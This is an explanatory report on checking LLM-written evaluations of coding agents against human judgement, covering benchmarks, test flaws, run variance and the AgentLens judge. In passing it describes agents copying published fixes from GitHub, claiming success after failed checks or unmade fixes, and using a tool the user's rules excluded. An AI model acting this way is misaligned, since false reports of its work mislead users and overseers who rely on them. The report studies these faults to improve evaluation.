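# Validating LLM-written evaluations of coding agents against human judgement

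## Background: coding agents, their trajectories and three ways to score them

A coding agent is a language model that works on a code repository over many steps, reading files, editing them and running commands. Developers and researchers compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the result. Most of these benchmarks check only whether the repository passes its tests after the agent stops. Some newer ones also give the record of the whole session to a second language model, called the judge. The judge writes a review of the agent's work, scores it, and may compare it with another agent's work on the same task. These reviews can cover much that tests miss, but they need to be checked because a fluent review can still be wrong.

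### Agents and harnesses

A language model on its own only produces text. The software that lets it act on a repository is called the harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) lists four things a harness must supply: a loop in which the model reasons, acts and sees the result; tools for reading and changing the environment; a way to manage what enters the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once; and some control, such as a step limit or an automatic verification, that works whether or not the model follows its instructions. Claude Code, for example, is a harness, and Claude is the model inside it.

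"Harness" also has an older meaning that still causes confusion. An *evaluation harness* is the program that runs agents through a set of tasks and records how they did. Macedo separates the two by when they act, with the agent's harness working during the task and the evaluation harness measuring from outside. From here on, "harness" alone means the agent's harness.

A benchmark score therefore reflects both the model and the harness, and a single run of one pairing is weak evidence about the model alone. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three harnesses, then repeated many of the runs unchanged. No harness led consistently. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, changing the harness flipped the pass or fail result on a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. Still, some pairings differed widely.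 The harness OpenCode trailed its two rivals by 8 to 9 points with one model on the easier tasks, and led one of them by 14 points with another model on the hard ones.

### How a benchmark runs an agent

SWE-bench Verified follows the usual procedure. Each of its 500 tasks is a real bug report or request from a public Python project. The evaluation harness sets up a clean copy of the repository, gives the agent the task text, and lets it work until it stops or reaches a limit. It then runs the project's tests. The attempt passes if the tests that used to fail now succeed and no other tests have broken. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls each attempt a trial, and recommends several trials per task because the same agent behaves differently from run to run.

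The clean copy prevents an unfair advantage that Anthropic saw in some of its internal evaluations, where Claude read the version history left over from earlier trials. Liu and Han had to discard their early runs, in which the agents had web access, because the agent fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models. A copied fix can pass a test suite just as an original one can, but the record of the session can show that the agent copied it.

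That record is the trajectory. It includes the messages, tool calls, edits, command output and final state of the repository. Anthropic uses the word more narrowly, excluding the final state, which it calls the *outcome*, because an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation. The wider sense is more useful for coding agents, because a judge needs both the agent's claim and the state of the code to check whether they match.

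Pass rates have other limits. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, by two Google engineers (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026), describes developers who see a benchmark score move by a few points and don't know why. The strongest agents are also nearing the maximum score on the older benchmarks. In Liu and Han's runs, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 93% to 95% of 391 ordinary SWE-bench Verified tasks, whichever harness it ran in. For a user, two such agents still differ, but mainly in how they work.

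### An invented session

Suppose a user of a Java billing program notices that the invoice list is out of order. The program compares dates as text, so 10 March comes before 9 March. The user asks an agent to fix the sorting and to leave the test files alone.

The agent finds the faulty comparison within a few steps and works out the right change. Its first call to the editing tool has malformed arguments, and the tool rejects it with an error message that names the problem. The agent sends the same malformed call three more times before it gets the format right. It then runs the test suite, which passes. It also runs a static check, which inspects code without running it, and this fails because the edit left an unused import behind. The agent ends by telling the user, "The sorting bug is fixed and all checks pass."

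The fix works, and the agent kept to the user's one condition. It also wasted several steps on an error explained in the tool's output, and it told the user something false. Faults like these occur in real sessions, and a test suite would catch neither.

### Three kinds of evidence

A benchmark can draw three kinds of evidence from such a session.

| Evidence | What goes in | What comes out | Result for the invented session |
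|---|---|---|---|
| Formal check | Usually the final repository, sometimes also the messages and tool calls | Pass or fail | The tests pass and the test files are unchanged; the static check fails, if the benchmark includes it |
| Written review | The whole trajectory, plus instructions for one dimension of quality | A short text with cited evidence, and a score | A review of tool use should cite the repeated edit; a review of communication should cite the false report |
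| Pairwise comparison | Two trajectories on the same task | A winner and a margin | The agent should lose to one that made the same fix in a single edit and admitted the failed check |

A formal check is a program that applies a fixed rule. It takes few resources to run and anyone can repeat it, but someone must think of the rule beforehand. If the benchmark's designers run only the test suite on the billing program, the session counts as a clean success.

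A language model produces the other two kinds. It can respond to faults that nobody listed in advance and explain a low score in words that a developer can act on. But its verdict may change from one run to the next, and may be wrong in ways that are hard to see from the text. That is why the last two rows of the table use "should". A judge might overlook the failed static check in a long log, or believe the agent's confident last message. Anthropic advises using formal checks where possible and judges where necessary, and calibrating the judges closely against human experts.

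### Where model judges came from

The standard reference for using one model to grade another is *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues. Benchmarks with one right answer no longer measured chat assistants well, and asking people which reply they preferred was slow and expensive, so the team tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could replace human raters. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions on subjects from creative writing to mathematics, and gathered about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers from 58 people, mostly graduate students. They also used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better reply. On the first-turn answers in MT-Bench, leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time, while two human raters agreed with each other 81% of the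 time. Counting ties, the figures were 66% and 63%. The claim that model judges reach human-level agreement comes from this study, which is now dated and covered short chat answers that a rater could read side by side. Even on those answers, agreement between GPT-4 and people rose from about 70% for chatbots of similar quality to nearly 100% for very unequal ones.

Zheng and colleagues also compared the two formats that judges still use, scoring each answer by itself and comparing two answers directly. Separate scoring scales more easily because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Direct comparison can pick up small differences that separate scores miss.

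Researchers have since applied the method to software engineering, where judges now assess code, commit messages and summaries of bug reports (*When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, 2026). Whole sessions are harder to judge. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, notes that a judge can assess a final state without knowing how the agent reached it, but must follow what may be hundreds of steps to assess a trajectory. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents that break rules, offers early evidence of how this affects judges. Its judges agreed well with people on several narrow checks but struggled with instruction following, which required tracking every action through a long log. We therefore can't assume that the 2023 figures apply to long trajectories.

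### AgentLens

AgentLens, a benchmark that the software company Explyt released in July 2026, combines all three kinds of evidence. Explyt makes a coding assistant for the IntelliJ IDEA programming environment and built the benchmark to test new versions of that assistant every night as well as to rank models. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and includes examples of the prompts that the judge receives.

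The public release has 16 scenarios, all in Java. Many came from interviews in which programmers described their work from that day or the day before. The interviewers asked when each activity had last come up, and gave less weight to rare ones. Other scenarios came from the chats of users who had agreed to anonymous data collection. The team reduced each chat to an anonymised summary and grouped the summaries by features such as technology and type of task. If a large group had no scenario yet, a programmer picked a matching open-source project, drafted a scenario with the coding assistant's help, and revised it by hand. The tasks therefore resemble everyday programming work, such as writing tests, cleaning up documentation and moving old database logic.

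Another language model plays the user. It sees the agent's messages, shortened tool calls, code changes and errors, then replies or ends the chat. Each of the 16 scenarios runs once with each of two user characters, giving 32 trajectories per agent. The default user is relaxed, offers little help and steps in only when something has clearly gone wrong. The "toxic" user is mildly frustrated and sometimes rude, but still wants the same task done and never misleads the agent on purpose. A third, helpful character exists, but the released scenarios do not use it. The trajectories are long, with an average of about 40 tool calls per session in the published report on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

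*AgentLens* (2026), Explyt's introduction to its own benchmark, follows one session from start to finish. Explyt's assistant, running Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, had to write unit tests for one class in an open-source web application. The simulated user named the class when asked and sent a link to a ticket with the requirements, but the link led to a "page not found" message. The agent then worked from the code alone, had trouble with the test runner, switched to another way of running the tests, and finished with 36 tests passing. The formal checks for this task cover only whether the project compiles and whether the new tests pass. The judge gave the end result full marks and each of the other four dimensions it scored, including instruction following and tool use, 0.5 out of 1.

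The faults in the invented session come from this material. Judges' reviews of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview describe final reports that claimed success after a recorded failure of a formatting check. In 15 of 21 reviews of another model, Kimi K2.6, the judge noted that the agent kept resending nearly identical malformed tool calls after the error message had listed the missing fields.

AgentLens also shows how an overall score can hide large differences. Its leaderboard averages the formal pass rate with the judge's scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gets almost the same result in Explyt's harness (70.2) as in Claude Code (70.1). But its formal pass rate is lower in Explyt's harness (81.2% against 90.6%), while the judge's score for its tool use is higher (83 against 58). This could be a real trade-off or a quirk of the judge, depending on how far the judge can be trusted. Explyt has an interest in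 the answer because its own product is on the leaderboard, and Podivilov and colleagues concede that some tasks may suit that product better than its rivals.

Two months earlier, a team from Microsoft and the University of Illinois had published an unrelated project also called *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026). They scored trajectories with fixed rules, without a model as judge, and found that 10.7% of passing trajectories involved a poor process, such as blind retries or missing verification. They named these "Lucky Passes". In this report, "AgentLens" always means Explyt's benchmark, and "the Lucky Pass study" means the Microsoft project.

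AgentLens has no formal study of whether its judge agrees with people, as Podivilov and colleagues acknowledge. They report small, informal experiments in which the judge seemed to agree with human raters at least as well as the raters agreed with each other, but they draw no firm conclusion. Explyt's introduction describes the same experience more strongly, calling the judge's agreement with people "consistently higher" than agreement between people. Both texts cite Zheng and colleagues for support, whose evidence comes from chat answers from 2023.

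One serious argument against treating human ratings as an obvious gold standard is that a rater must read a very long session and apply several pages of instructions to it, and tired people make mistakes. If human ratings are unreliable on this material, agreement with them proves less, and we need some other way to show that a model's review of a session matches what a competent person would have written.

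## Formal checks: what a pass shows and what it misses

A formal check applies a rule fixed in advance and returns pass or fail, so a sound check gives the same verdict every time it runs on the same record. AgentLens has eleven such checks, which Explyt calls verifiers. They cover much more than the test suite.

### The verifiers in AgentLens

| Type | What the verifiers test | Result for the invented billing session |
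|---|---|---|
| Repository state | Whether the agent changed files outside an allowed set; whether it changed the files it had to change; whether files match a reference line by line | Pass, although a line-by-line match could reject a correct fix that the agent wrote differently |
| Text patterns | How often a pattern occurs in the agent's messages, in its tool calls and their results, or in the Java source; whether the path of a new file fits a pattern | Could catch the repeated edit, if someone had written a pattern for that error message |
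| Test execution | Whether every test passes; whether the tests cover a minimum share of a given class | Pass |
| Command output | Whether a build task runs and, optionally, whether its output contains a pattern often enough | Fail, if the task is the project's own static check |
| Static analysis | Whether the programming environment finds errors, or optionally warnings, in given files | Fail, if warnings count, since an unused import is normally only a warning in Java |

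The designer of a scenario picks the verifiers that suit it. The scenario passes only if every verifier passes, although Podivilov and colleagues also record the fraction that passed. Under this rule, an agent that satisfied each of four independent verifiers 95% of the time would pass the scenario only about 81% of the time. Anthropic describes a less strict alternative, in which a weighted total must reach a threshold. But requiring every verifier to pass makes sense for a condition like "leave the test files alone", because good work elsewhere doesn't make up for breaking it.

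Adding the project's static check changes the billing session's result from pass to fail, but only because of the unused import, which is the session's least important problem. The agent's false report to the user could do more harm, and no verifier has checked it.

A verifier could use a text pattern to find "all checks pass" in the last message. But that sentence is a fault only because a check had failed, so the verifier would also have to compare the message with earlier command output, and it would still miss other wordings such as "everything is green". AgentLens accepts custom verifiers, so a programmer could write one for this case, but nobody could write one for every false statement an agent might make to a user.

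People tend to read a benchmark score as if passing the tests meant the agent had done good work. That is true only if the tests accept correct code and reject incorrect code, one run is typical of the agent, the agent reached its result in a reasonable way, and the people responsible for the code would want the result. Researchers have now tested all four of these assumptions.

### Whether the tests recognise correct code

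The tests in SWE-bench come from the pull requests that fixed each bug. A pull request is a proposed change that a project's maintainers review before merging it into the main code. Each pull request's author wrote the tests to check one particular fix, but the benchmark uses them to grade other fixes for the same bug.

Some tests are too weak to catch incorrect patches. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives the example of PolyFit, a curve-fitting function that should handle missing data. The test covers only cases where both the x and y values have gaps, and an incorrect patch from an IBM agent passed it. *UTBoost* (2025) added new tests and found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified where the original tests were insufficient. Of 584 patches that had passed those tasks, 92 (15.7%) were wrong. That rate applies only to tasks with weak tests, but *What's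 in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a broader estimate from an earlier study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified, in which 7.8% of passing patches were incorrect.

*SWE-ABS* (2026) gives two reasons why an incorrect patch can pass the tests. The tests may never run the code that the patch affects, or they may run it but accept behaviour that is only superficially right. The paper also assumes that a correct patch must pass the developers' tests, which is doubtful.

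OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks, which is about 16% of the whole benchmark even if every other task is sound. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that were not in the task description. For example, one test file imports a function named `get_annotation`, so if a valid solution gives the function another name, the test file crashes before any test runs. In another 18.8%, the tests checked functionality that was not in the description. One task describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three.

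Such tests can also reward an agent for having seen the answer. On a task in Django, a web framework, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows it remembered the parameter from Django's published release notes. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on this benchmark.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), the newest work on the problem, loosens the suspect requirement in a test and regrades old patches. Its initial data suggest that many rejected patches should be rechecked. On tasks that model judges flagged as too demanding, 90% of failing patches from leading submissions failed only the tests for the requested change and broke nothing that had worked before. The figure was 51% on tasks that no judge flagged.

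It is less clear how often tests reject good work overall. Maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and found a wrongly rejected patch on only one of 27 tasks. This is compatible with OpenAI's result, because OpenAI deliberately picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, where bad tests should be most common, and METR's sample was small and not random. Both results suggest that a persistent failure is weaker evidence against an agent than an occasional one.

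### Whether one run is typical

Explyt tested the stability of AgentLens by running one setup five times. The setup was GLM-5.1, a mid-range model that Explyt hosted itself, running in Explyt's own harness. The team wanted a model that would complete many scenarios but be unreliable on some.

The agent was run five times on each of 32 pairings of a scenario and a simulated user. It passed 15 pairings in all five runs, failed one in all five, and passed the other 16 in some runs and failed them in others. Its success rate is 97% if one success in five is enough (pass@5), 72.5% in an average run, and 47% if it must succeed every time (pass^5). For a user who needs reliability, pass^5 matters most.

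The overall score, which Explyt calls the quality index, varied little, with a mean of 67.28 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 0.94. The formal pass rate, one of its six components, accounted for 60.5% of that variance, partly because a formal result switches between 0 and 100 while a judge's score can change by half a step. This doesn't show that the judge's scores are more accurate, since a judge that gave every session 0.5 would add no variance.

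A rough calculation from the five GLM-5.1 runs gives a single run's formal pass rate a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, assuming the points change result independently. The apparent trade-off for Claude Sonnet 4.6 depends on its higher formal pass rate in Claude Code, a difference of only three points out of 32. If Sonnet's results vary nearly as much as GLM-5.1's, one run in each harness can't establish that Sonnet passes more often in Claude Code.

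An objective check can thus be a noisy measure of an agent, because the agent writes different code each time, even though the check always gives the same code the same verdict. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that closely matching scores may show only that the scorer is stable, since a coarse check can give very different trajectories the same mark. It describes a comparison, made without repeated runs, that one setup won by 0.054. A single task had contributed an advantage of 0.300.

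Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this noise on a much larger scale in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They ran twelve setups ten times each on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 trajectories. The pass rates of the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the setup. Results still varied at temperature zero, which should remove the randomness from the model's choice of words, because rounding and the way servers group requests alter the output slightly. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and these small early differences led to different strategies.

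*WatchPoint* (2026), a benchmark for web development, offers a similar comparison between two setups that differed only in what happened after a failed first attempt. Their first attempts should have matched, but the results differed on 113 of 980 tasks, even at temperature zero.

Repeating the runs is the remedy, but it is expensive. A power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues, summarised in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), found that a 500-task benchmark needs about 9 runs to detect a 2-point gain and about 36 to detect a 1-point gain. A set of 32 points needs many more runs for the same precision, and a single AgentLens run with Claude Opus 4.7 can cost more than $100.

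### Whether the agent worked sensibly

An agent can pass the tests after working badly. In the Lucky Pass study, Sahoo and colleagues tried to count such cases. They collected 2,614 trajectories from eight models, all run in the OpenHands harness, on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Their method needs several successful examples of each task, so they kept only the 47 tasks with at least five passing runs. This left 1,815 trajectories, of which 1,136 had passed.

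A program first labels every step as exploration, implementation, verification or orchestration (planning and bookkeeping). Each label depends on the steps before it, so opening a file counts as exploration at the start of a session but as verification if the agent has just edited that file. The program then merges five passing runs into a branching map of known ways to solve the task. Runs that begin with equivalent steps share a path, and the map branches where their steps diverge. Two steps can be equivalent without being identical, for instance if they read overlapping parts of the same file. The map never includes the run being scored.

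The program compares each run with the map and gives it a score out of 100:

*q* = 0.25 × coverage + 0.25 × coherence + 0.18 × stages + 0.12 × workflow + 0.10 × alignment + 0.10 × outcome

Each term ranges from 0 to 100. Coverage is the share of the best-matching path that the run visited. Coherence is high when the agent moves forward from exploring to editing to testing, and falls with backtracking and blind retries. The next two terms compare the kinds of work in the run and their order with those in the reference. Alignment compares the individual steps. Outcome is 100 for any run that passed.

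A passing run that scores below 47 is a Lucky Pass. There were 122 of these, 10.7% of all passing runs. In 42 of them the agent reached a fix through trial and error, in 41 it made a partial fix that passed because the tests were weak, and in 19 it made a quick edit and never verified it. In five more it explored for far too long. In one of those five, GPT-4.1 fixed a Django bug with a one-line change, saw the relevant tests pass at step 43, and continued for another 57 steps.

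The remaining 15 are a problem for the method because Sahoo and colleagues describe them as valid solutions that differed from the map. Without them, the rate falls to 9.4%.

The rate also depends on the cut-off, which the team took from a pilot study rather than from developers' judgements of what is careless. In the pilot, that cut-off best separated passing from failing runs on a related but different score. A program assigned all the categories, and some of its results are odd. On one task in the Requests library, which produced 16 Lucky Passes, the team describes two passing runs in which the agent never edited the source code. Tests that fail before a fix should not pass without one, so either the record is missing an edit or something is wrong with that task's tests.

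The differences between models are harder to dismiss. The share of Lucky Passes ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1, and excluding the 15 valid solutions did not change the order of the models. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 77.3% of its attempts, but 18.7% of those passes were lucky, and about half of the lucky passes were quick, untested edits. The pass rate does not show how many passes were lucky, which a developer choosing between these models would want to know.

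### Whether maintainers would accept the result

The most direct way to test whether passing code is good enough to merge is to show it to the people who make that decision. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. An earlier METR study, from August 2025, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of its attempts at 18 real tasks, but none of the 15 pull requests that METR's staff reviewed was fit to merge as it stood.

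In the later study, the maintainers could accept a pull request or ask for changes, and had to give their main reason. METR didn't tell them who had written the code. It also mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these.

That result shows how noisy expert judgement is, and METR used it as a baseline by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its patches accepted therefore gets an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the automated grader's pass rates were on average 24.2 percentage points (standard error 2.7) higher than the maintainers' acceptance rates, compared with 34.9 points before it. METR estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the pull requests that pass the tests, even allowing for the noise in their decisions.

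The correction assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches about as often as good human ones. This is reasonable but hard to verify, since a maintainer may recognise an old human patch or a model's habits. Much of the noise seems to arise in the final decision. The maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to mergeable, including some they declined to merge. METR therefore repeated the analysis with that lower threshold, and the models' scores were still roughly half their scores from the automated grader.

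Some patches were rejected because they didn't solve the problem or broke other code, which better tests could have caught. Others worked but were rejected for poor code quality, because they were too long or ignored the project's conventions. GPT-5 did much worse on code quality than the Anthropic models. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, which would hardly affect a pass rate.

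The size of the gap varied by project, from 18.3 points in scikit-learn to 43.1 in pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one maintainer each, so we can't separate the project's standards from that person's. Unlike in ordinary work, the maintainers lacked their usual automated tools, and the agents had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of mergeable work, and expects that better prompting would fix many of the faults. The models are more than a year old, so the gap for current agents may be different.

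Even a maintainer's approval doesn't show that code is good. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) tracked 6,774 pull requests by agents after real projects merged them. Their odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times those for human work in the same repositories, and almost nothing visible at merge time predicted which ones would need fixing.

### The case for tests

All four premises fail often enough to matter, so passing tests doesn't establish that the work is good. But any alternative has to improve on tests, which are cheap to run and repeatable. When a test fails, it usually points to a specific condition that a developer can examine. Human review can be less repeatable, as in METR's study, where maintainers rejected almost a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had accepted.

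Repeatability also makes faults in tests easier to find. OpenAI's engineers could point to the line that imports `get_annotation`. Researchers can correct a test and regrade years of stored patches without running an agent again, as *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* does. When an LLM judge misreads a long trajectory, there may be no such line, and correcting the prompt may introduce new mistakes elsewhere.

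Finally, running a test involves no personal taste, so the result doesn't depend on which company trained the agent or how confidently the agent describes its work. The person who wrote the test may have had preferences, such as requiring one function name, but those preferences are fixed and open to inspection. METR still regards benchmarks as useful for comparing models.

These strengths make formal checks useful even for faults they can't detect alone. In the billing session, anyone reading the agent's final message can compare it with a firm fact, the failed static check, even though that check alone doesn't show whether the agent was honest.

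## Written reviews: how a model turns a trajectory into text and a score

In AgentLens, the reader making that comparison is also a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. It reviews every session on the leaderboard five times, once for each dimension of quality, so an agent's 32 sessions yield 160 reviews. Each review contains a few sentences of text, some lines of evidence and a score.

### What the judge reads and writes

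Podivilov and colleagues print the whole prompt for one dimension, Pitfalls, which covers avoidable mistakes in how the agent worked. The prompt gives the model the role of a coding expert and objective critic, and includes the warning "Vagueness leads to your death." The material from the session comes after these instructions.

The transcript takes up most of the prompt. Explyt's software shortens some long passages, so the judge may not see a complete log. A summary of the agent's actions follows, with all its code changes, its latest commands and any errors that the programming environment still finds in the project. The last item is the reason the session ended, such as a timeout. The prompt does not include the results of the formal verifiers, so the judge must work out from the transcript whether the code passed its tests.

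The summary makes some false claims easy to catch. For example, if an agent reports a fix that isn't in the list of code changes, the judge can notice without searching through forty tool calls.

The simulated user's reason for ending the chat is less neutral evidence, and the judge reads it as part of the record. In the session described in Explyt's introduction, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote unit tests, and the relaxed default user ended the chat with a note praising the agent for creating a "comprehensive test class" and verifying it successfully. Explyt reports no test of whether removing the note would change any scores.

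The instructions limit the judge to one dimension and to the agent's behaviour, so a mistake by the simulated user shouldn't lower the score. For each distinct pitfall, the judge must give a category, a severity, a frequency, a short quotation as evidence and a probable cause. It then writes a review of two to five sentences, followed by at most six lines of evidence and finally a score of 0 ("miserable"), 0.5 ("tolerable") or 1 ("actually good").

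In one evidence line about the Haiku session, the judge called the agent's trouble with the test runner a repeated tool fault of medium severity and quoted the error `ClassNotFoundException`. It said the fault occurred because the agent kept using an unsuitable runner when a more reliable one was available. A developer can find the quoted error in the transcript within seconds. Deciding whether "medium" is right takes longer, and checking whether the judge overlooked something worse requires reading the session.

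The score comes after the text because a language model writes one word after another, so a score at the end can depend on the reasons before it. This order doesn't guarantee that the score will depend on those reasons.

### Telling the five dimensions apart

| Dimension | What the judge assesses | What it should find in the invented billing session |
|---|---|---|
| EndResult | Whether the final result is complete and fit for the user's purpose | The sorting works; the unused import is a small flaw |
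| InstructionCompliance | Whether the agent followed explicit rules, steps and their order, however good the result | The agent left the test files alone, as the user asked |
| Pitfalls | Fixable failures that hindered the user, such as loops, missing validation or stopping too early | The repeated edit and the false claim of success |
| Pleasantness | Whether the agent was clear, accurate, concise and helpful towards the user | A clear and concise last message that is untrue |
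| ToolCalls | Whether the agent chose tools well, used them correctly and recovered from errors | Four malformed calls before the agent corrected the format |

The dimensions are easiest to separate when an agent does well on one and badly on another. Suppose the billing user had asked to approve a plan before any edits, but the agent had made the correct change straight away. EndResult should be high and InstructionCompliance low. Podivilov and colleagues found a similar split when they compared two strong models. According to the reviews, GPT-5.5 was better at keeping to the required message format and waiting for confirmation, while Claude Opus 4.7 covered more of what the user needed.

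ToolCalls and Pitfalls are harder to tell apart. A single wrong argument that the agent corrects at once belongs under ToolCalls. If the agent keeps sending the wrong argument, it is also in a loop that wastes the user's time, so the error belongs under Pitfalls too.

A false claim by the agent can affect nearly every score in a review. In one session with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the agent claimed to have fixed the code that compares two items for sorting, but the final code contained no such fix. The summaries for EndResult, Pitfalls and ToolCalls all mention this. Each mention is defensible, because the user didn't get the fix (EndResult), the agent stopped without checking (Pitfalls), and its edits had failed (ToolCalls). But it would be a mistake to read the three low scores as three separate problems.

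In a smaller example from the Haiku session, the user's instructions required the agent to open GitHub tickets through a dedicated GitHub connection, but the agent used a general web tool. The judge rated this as high severity under InstructionCompliance, medium under Pitfalls and low under ToolCalls. These ratings can be consistent, because breaking an explicit rule is a more serious failure to follow instructions than it is a mistake in choosing tools. Under Pleasantness, the judge praised the agent for carrying on sensibly after the page failed to load.

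In the same set of reviews, the judge attached the severity label "low" to strengths as well as faults, including the line "Broad method coverage achieved". A program that added up the labels alone would count some of the praise as criticism.

### Adding up the pitfalls

The Pitfalls prompt includes a scoring system that deducts 1 point for a low-severity pitfall, 3 for medium and 7 for high. The deduction doubles if the fault is repeated. Several failures with the same cause count as one pitfall.

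In the billing session, a judge could reasonably rate the false report as high severity because the user might rely on it. It happened once, so the deduction is 7 points. The four malformed edits have one cause, so they count as a single repeated pitfall. At medium severity, the deduction for them is 3 × 2 = 6 points, which brings the total deduction to 13.

The result depends heavily on the labels, which the prompt doesn't define. A judge citing the same evidence as the one who reached 13 could consider the false report only a medium fault and get 3 + 6 = 9, or also consider the repeated edit minor and get 3 + 2 = 5.

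The published prompt also lacks a rule for turning the total into a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The judge must calculate the total, but the prompt doesn't specify whether 13 points, for example, are tolerable or miserable. The pairwise prompt has a fixed table for this step.

The Pitfalls review of the Haiku session lists four medium-severity faults, two that happened once and two that happened repeatedly. They add up to 3 + 3 + 6 + 6 = 18 points, although the published review omits the total that the prompt requires. The judge gave the session 0.5. If 18 points are tolerable, 13 should be too, but no instruction prevents the judge from scoring another session with 13 points as 0.

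Publishing a cut-off would easily fix this gap. Anyone could then recalculate the score from the listed pitfalls, and disagreements would only be about whether a fault was real, repeated or severe.

The scale is coarse. "Tolerable" covers both a session with one annoying loop and a session with four medium faults, so two agents can get the same score despite quite different amounts of trouble. Averaging over 32 sessions recovers some detail, but only if the judge applies the same thresholds each time.

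Small changes to a judge's instructions can move those lines. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) varied the design of judges built on ten reasoning models. When the judges rated sentences for sentiment and toxicity, changing the rating scale shifted the measured bias by up to 0.93 points. When they marked answers as right or wrong, detailed prompts lowered their leniency by 28.9 percentage points and changing the model lowered it by up to 56.1, although accuracy rarely changed much. These texts were short, but there is no obvious reason why long trajectories would be easier to score consistently. A Pitfalls average of 64 therefore means little unless the same judge has scored other agents with the same prompt.

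### The quality index

The quality index is the unweighted mean of the five judge scores and the formal pass rate, each on a scale from 0 to 100:

*Q* = (EndResult + InstructionCompliance + Pitfalls + Pleasantness + ToolCalls + Formal) / 6

Claude Opus 4.7 leads the table in Explyt's harness. Its judge scores are 94, 75, 64, 92 and 83, and it passes 81.2% of the formal checks. Its index is the mean of these six numbers, 489.2 / 6 = 81.5. Explyt's introduction describes the index as a mean of the judge scores only, but the numbers there include the formal pass rate. Haiku 4.5's published index of 58.17 matches the mean of all six numbers, while its five judge scores alone average 54.8.

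Five sixths of the index comes from one judge model, GPT-5.4, whose scores are the main reason Opus 4.7 ranks first. By formal pass rate alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code would be first, followed by both DeepSeek models, and Opus 4.7 would tie for fifth. Podivilov and colleagues would say, with some justification, that this is the purpose of the benchmark, since the formal checks miss most of what a user notices.

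Using one judge for every agent at least holds them all to the same standard, and standards can differ widely between judges. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve models graded 977 Brazilian school essays. All twelve tracked the human scores about equally well, yet the harshest and most lenient judges differed by an average of 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the scores by 133 points. If Explyt replaces GPT-5.4 with a newer judge, it will have to regrade the old trajectories before comparing them with new ones.

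The equal weights are also a choice. Podivilov and colleagues defend them as the simplest option and report that the resulting ranking mostly matches their developers' "vibe check" from reading the reports. This is weak support, because those reports are full of the judge's own reviews. Asking developers who had used the agents without seeing any reviews would have been a more independent check.

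### Five judgements or one impression?

Across 15 of the systems on the leaderboard, the five judge scores mostly rise and fall together, so they may not measure different things. The ten correlations between pairs of judge scores average 0.87, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The highest is 0.96, between Pitfalls and Pleasantness. The judge scores correlate less closely with the formal pass rate, at 0.59 on average.

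Two explanations are plausible. Good agents may be good at most things, as Podivilov and colleagues suggest, or the judge's overall assessment of a session may influence all five scores. Researchers who study human raters call this influence a halo effect.

Each of these explanations could produce the raw correlations. Sunkavalli makes the same point about essays, where a good writer does well on both grammar and argument, so high correlations between sub-scores aren't by themselves evidence of a halo effect. A halo effect would produce the gap between 0.87 and 0.59, but so would the noise in a pass-or-fail measure with only 32 results per run.

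The leaderboard lists GLM-5.1 twice, because Explyt hosted one version itself and reached the other through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various model providers. The OpenRouter version passed more of the formal checks (80.6% against 72.5%) but scored 4 to 15 points lower on every judge dimension. The provider may have made it slower or less reliable in ways that the formal checks missed, or a few unpleasant sessions may have lowered all five judge scores. Some of the difference may also be chance, since the hosted version's figures average five runs.

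Podivilov and colleagues tried to remove the effect of general quality by dividing each score by the agent's index. The strong positive correlations then disappeared, and they concluded that the dimensions "carry largely non-redundant information", but the division itself caused much of the drop in correlation.

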